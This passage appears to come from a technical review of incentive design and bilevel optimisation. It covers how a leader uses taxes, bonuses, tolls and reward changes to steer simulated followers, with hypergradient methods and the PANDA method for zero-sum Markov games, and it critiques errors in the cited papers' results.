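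The government maximises social welfare, measured as consumption net of VAT plus five times the logarithm of tax revenue, minus a penalty for household debt. All tax rates start at 30%. HPGD raised welfare by about 25%. It quickly increased the income tax, which brings in revenue. It kept VAT low on the second good, the most popular on average, and raised it on the least popular good, apparently to about 190%.

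These rates should not be read as policy advice. The heavy weight on revenue favours high taxes, and the permitted range includes income taxes above 100%, at which working reduces a household's savings. The zeroth-order search took longer but reached about the same welfare with nearly equal VAT rates on the three goods. Welfare in this model therefore seems to depend little on how VAT differs between goods, so the VAT pattern that HPGD found is only weakly determined.

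The main text of Thoma and colleagues' paper describes the experiment as using a temperature of 0.2 and tax rates of up to 300%, while the appendix gives 0.3 and 200%. Further runs at temperatures of 0.1 and 0.3 had similar results, so the temperature probably matters little here.

### Paying to find out the follower's type

Both experiments average over the types because the leader offers everyone the same terms, which can reduce the leader's earnings. In the earlier example with two equal groups, whose effort costs were 1 and 1.8, the best common bonus earned the leader 0.96 on average. A leader who could tell the groups apart would offer them bonuses of 1.28 and 2.02 and earn 1.25.

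Wei, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Active Inference through Incentive Design in Markov Decision Processes*, use payments to tell types apart. Their leader knows the possible types, including each one's rewards and transition probabilities, but not which type it faces. It sees the follower only through unreliable sensors. It chooses payments that make the types behave differently, by minimising the cost of the payments plus the entropy of the type T given the observations Y:

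H(T | Y) = −Σ_y P(y) Σ_i P(i | y) log₂ P(i | y)

For two equally likely types, this is 1 if the observations reveal nothing and 0 if they always identify the type. To differentiate it, the leader writes the probability of an observation sequence as a product of matrices, one per time step, and applies the product rule. The softmax derivative then gives the effect of the payments on each type's policy. With four sensors and 13 observations, there are more than a billion possible sequences, so Wei and colleagues estimate the gradient from a sample of 2,000.

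In the first simulation, two kinds of rescue robot head for either of two flags, one of them surrounded by fire. The penalty for entering a fire is 0.1 for one kind and 20 for the other. At first both kinds go to the safe flag, and the entropy is 0.793. A larger reward at the dangerous flag attracts only the robots with the smaller penalty and reduces the entropy to 0.153, about as much uncertainty as a 2% chance of misidentifying each robot. In the second simulation, the types differ mainly in how precisely they move, and the entropy falls from 0.945 to 0.390.

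The printed payments contain errors. In the first simulation, the payment is reported to increase from 1 to 0.291, which is a decrease. The final objective, 0.299, is the entropy plus 0.05 times the payment, which implies a payment of about 2.9. The second simulation's final payment appears as both 5 and 0.5, but only 5 is consistent with the reported increase from 1.

The method also needs myopic followers. If low-cost workers expect the leader to cut their bonus once it has identified them, they have a reason to imitate high-cost workers.

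### Followers who affect one another

Households in the tax model do not compete with each other, so each one's best response depends only on the taxes. Firms in a market and drivers on a road respond to each other as well as to the leader, so the leader has to predict a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no follower can gain by changing only its own.

Suppose an intruder tries door A or door B while a sentinel guards one of them. The intruder earns 1 if it picks the unguarded door, and the sentinel loses 1. The leader wants to keep the sentinel away from A, so it makes the sentinel pay the intruder x whenever the sentinel guards A. At x = 0, both sides choose each door half the time. With a temperature of 0.1 and the intruder's behaviour held fixed, the sentinel's chance of guarding A would fall at a rate of 2.5 per unit of x. But the intruder responds by trying A more often, which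 draws the sentinel back. At the equilibrium, the sentinel's chance of guarding A falls at a rate of only 0.10, while the intruder's chance of trying A rises at a rate of 0.48. In the limit of zero temperature, the penalty changes only the intruder's behaviour.

The implicit formula extends to this case. Let θ contain the policy parameters of all followers, and let u(x, θ) contain the gradient of each follower's objective in its own parameters. At an equilibrium u is zero, so:

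dθ*/dx = −u_θ⁻¹ u_x

The matrix u_θ replaces the Hessian. Its rows come from different objectives, so it is generally not symmetric, and the conjugate gradient method no longer applies.

In *Differentiable Arbitrating in Zero-sum Markov Games*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2023) apply this formula to two players with opposed rewards. The players also receive an entropy bonus, which makes the equilibrium unique. They tested the method on two small grid games, in which the designer sets two bonuses to make the players explore more cells. It needed about 5 designer steps, compared with 12 for Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to past scores, and 100 for a grid search. The extra derivatives lengthened each step from 3 hours to 3.5, but the method was still about twice as fast as Bayesian optimisation overall. Gradients have the smallest advantage over search when there are so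 few parameters to set, and the test does not show how well the method works with larger reward functions.

#### One step for the designer, one for the followers

*Differentiable Arbitrating* solves the game again after each change in the bonuses. *Inducing Equilibria via Incentives* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by having the followers and the designer each take one step per round. The designer puts the followers' current strategies into the implicit formula as if they were at equilibrium. The estimate is wrong at first but becomes exact if both sides converge. Liu and colleagues prove that the method converges to the best incentives if the equilibrium is unique and stable and the designer's loss is strongly convex in the incentives. Strong convexity is a demanding condition, since even the single-follower bonus examples can have several peaks.

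In one test, 100 simulated firms sell the same good at a price of 100 minus total output, and their pollution is taxed. If every firm keeps producing, raising one firm's tax by 0.1 per unit cuts its output by 0.099, but the other 99 firms together add 0.098, so total output hardly changes. A designer who assumed the other firms' output was fixed would expect both that firm's output and total output to fall by 0.05. The tax can still reduce pollution by moving production to cleaner firms, and the derivative through the equilibrium measures that shift.

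The single-loop method found the taxes in 2.09 seconds. Solving for the equilibrium at every step took 11.29 seconds with the implicit formula and 71.56 seconds with unrolling. The single-loop method needed more rounds, 813 compared with 626 and 519, but each round was much faster.

In a second test, the designer set tolls on 20 links of the Sioux Falls road network to reduce congestion. The share of travellers on a route can approach zero, where the updates break down. Liu and colleagues therefore mix each strategy with a small, shrinking amount of uniform randomness. Without the added randomness, the algorithm failed after a few rounds.

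Games can also have several equilibria. If these are isolated, the formula works at each of them, and the designer tracks whichever one the followers reach. If they form a continuous set, the matrix has no inverse. In that case, Liu and colleagues assume that people choose with some randomness, which has the same smoothing effect as an entropy bonus. But a little randomness does not guarantee a unique equilibrium in every game. For example, two drivers who each want to keep to the same side of the road as the other can still settle on either side. For games that are not zero-sum, Wang and colleagues therefore also require the game to be monotone, which excludes such coordination problems.

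#### Avoiding the inverse

Zheng, King and Lu (2026) point out in *Bilevel Optimization over Saddle Points of Zero-Sum Markov Games* that hypergradient formulas for a single follower, such as HPGD's, do not apply to two opposing followers. Each player's Q-values depend on the other's policy, which also changes with x.

For a small zero-sum game with known transitions, the closed form needs only a small change. At the equilibrium, small changes in either player's policy have no first-order effect on the value of the game, so the envelope theorem still gives the value's derivative as the expected discounted sum of reward derivatives. Differentiating the two softmax equations in each state then gives a small linear system for the change in both policies, with two equations in the two-door example.

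Zheng and colleagues instead avoid the hypergradient with PANDA, a penalty method that works from sampled trajectories. The penalty is the players' total gain from deviating, as in Shen and colleagues' method for two followers. PANDA keeps four policies, one for each player in the leader's plan and a best response to each of those. The leader estimates the penalty's gradient in x by pairing each planned policy with the best response to it and comparing the average reward derivatives from the two pairings. To bring the squared hypergradient down to ε, PANDA needs on the order of 1/ε leader steps and 1/ε³ samples, the same as Gaur and colleagues' 2025 method for a single follower. The proof assumes that the penalised objective satisfies the PL condition and that every action's probability stays above a fixed minimum, which softmax logits do not guarantee.

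In a random game with five states, PANDA came close to an oracle that used exact hypergradients. With a penalty weight of 1, the leader planned on a high payoff but the players were far from equilibrium, as in the example of the employer who expected careful work for no bonus. Weights of 4 and 10 brought the players close to equilibrium.

The main test was a larger version of the sentinel's problem. On a 5 × 5 grid, the sentinel tries to catch an intruder, and the leader adjusts the rewards to keep the sentinel out of six restricted cells. With the same number of trajectories, PANDA led to fewer visits to these cells than the earlier methods, including *Differentiable Arbitrating*, and it also did best on a 20 × 20 grid. Each result is an average over only three seeds. The leader faced no penalty for changing the rewards, so the test shows control over the equilibrium but not whether that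 control would be worthwhile if there were a penalty.

### Agents that pay one another

In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020), the players themselves hand out the incentives, whereas all the methods above have a single designer outside the game. Each agent learns a function that takes its own observation and the other agents' actions and returns a reward for each of the others. The recipients update their policies using their own rewards plus the incentives. The giver then differentiates its own return through those updates to improve its incentive function. The basic version assumes that each agent knows the others' parameters and gradients, while a later version uses learned models of the others instead.

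This is one-step unrolling, which can badly underestimate the recipient's eventual response. In the bonus example at x = 1 and λ = 0.5, the full response term is 1.0, which outweighs the direct term of −0.5. If the recipient takes a single gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1, the response term is only 0.0125. A giver who bore the full cost of the bonus and counted only that step would stop paying it. However, the one-step derivative suits agents that keep revising their incentives together and may never reach an equilibrium.

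### Real people and markets

No real person was paid, taxed or fined in these experiments. The tolls were the most realistic case because the road network is real, but the travellers were simulated. Thoma and colleagues list real-world applications as future work.

One obstacle is that the leader has to change the terms many times. HPGD took about 5,000 steps to leave the local optimum on the grid, and the follower adapted fully after each one. A government that revised its taxes once a year would have to take nearly all of its steps in a simulation, and the quality of the resulting taxes would depend on how accurately the simulation modeled households' preferences, temperature and discount factor.

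Online platforms can change payments far more often. Wei and colleagues suggest that ride-sharing companies could use surge prices and completion bonuses to learn about their drivers. But drivers may not have adapted to one price before it changes.
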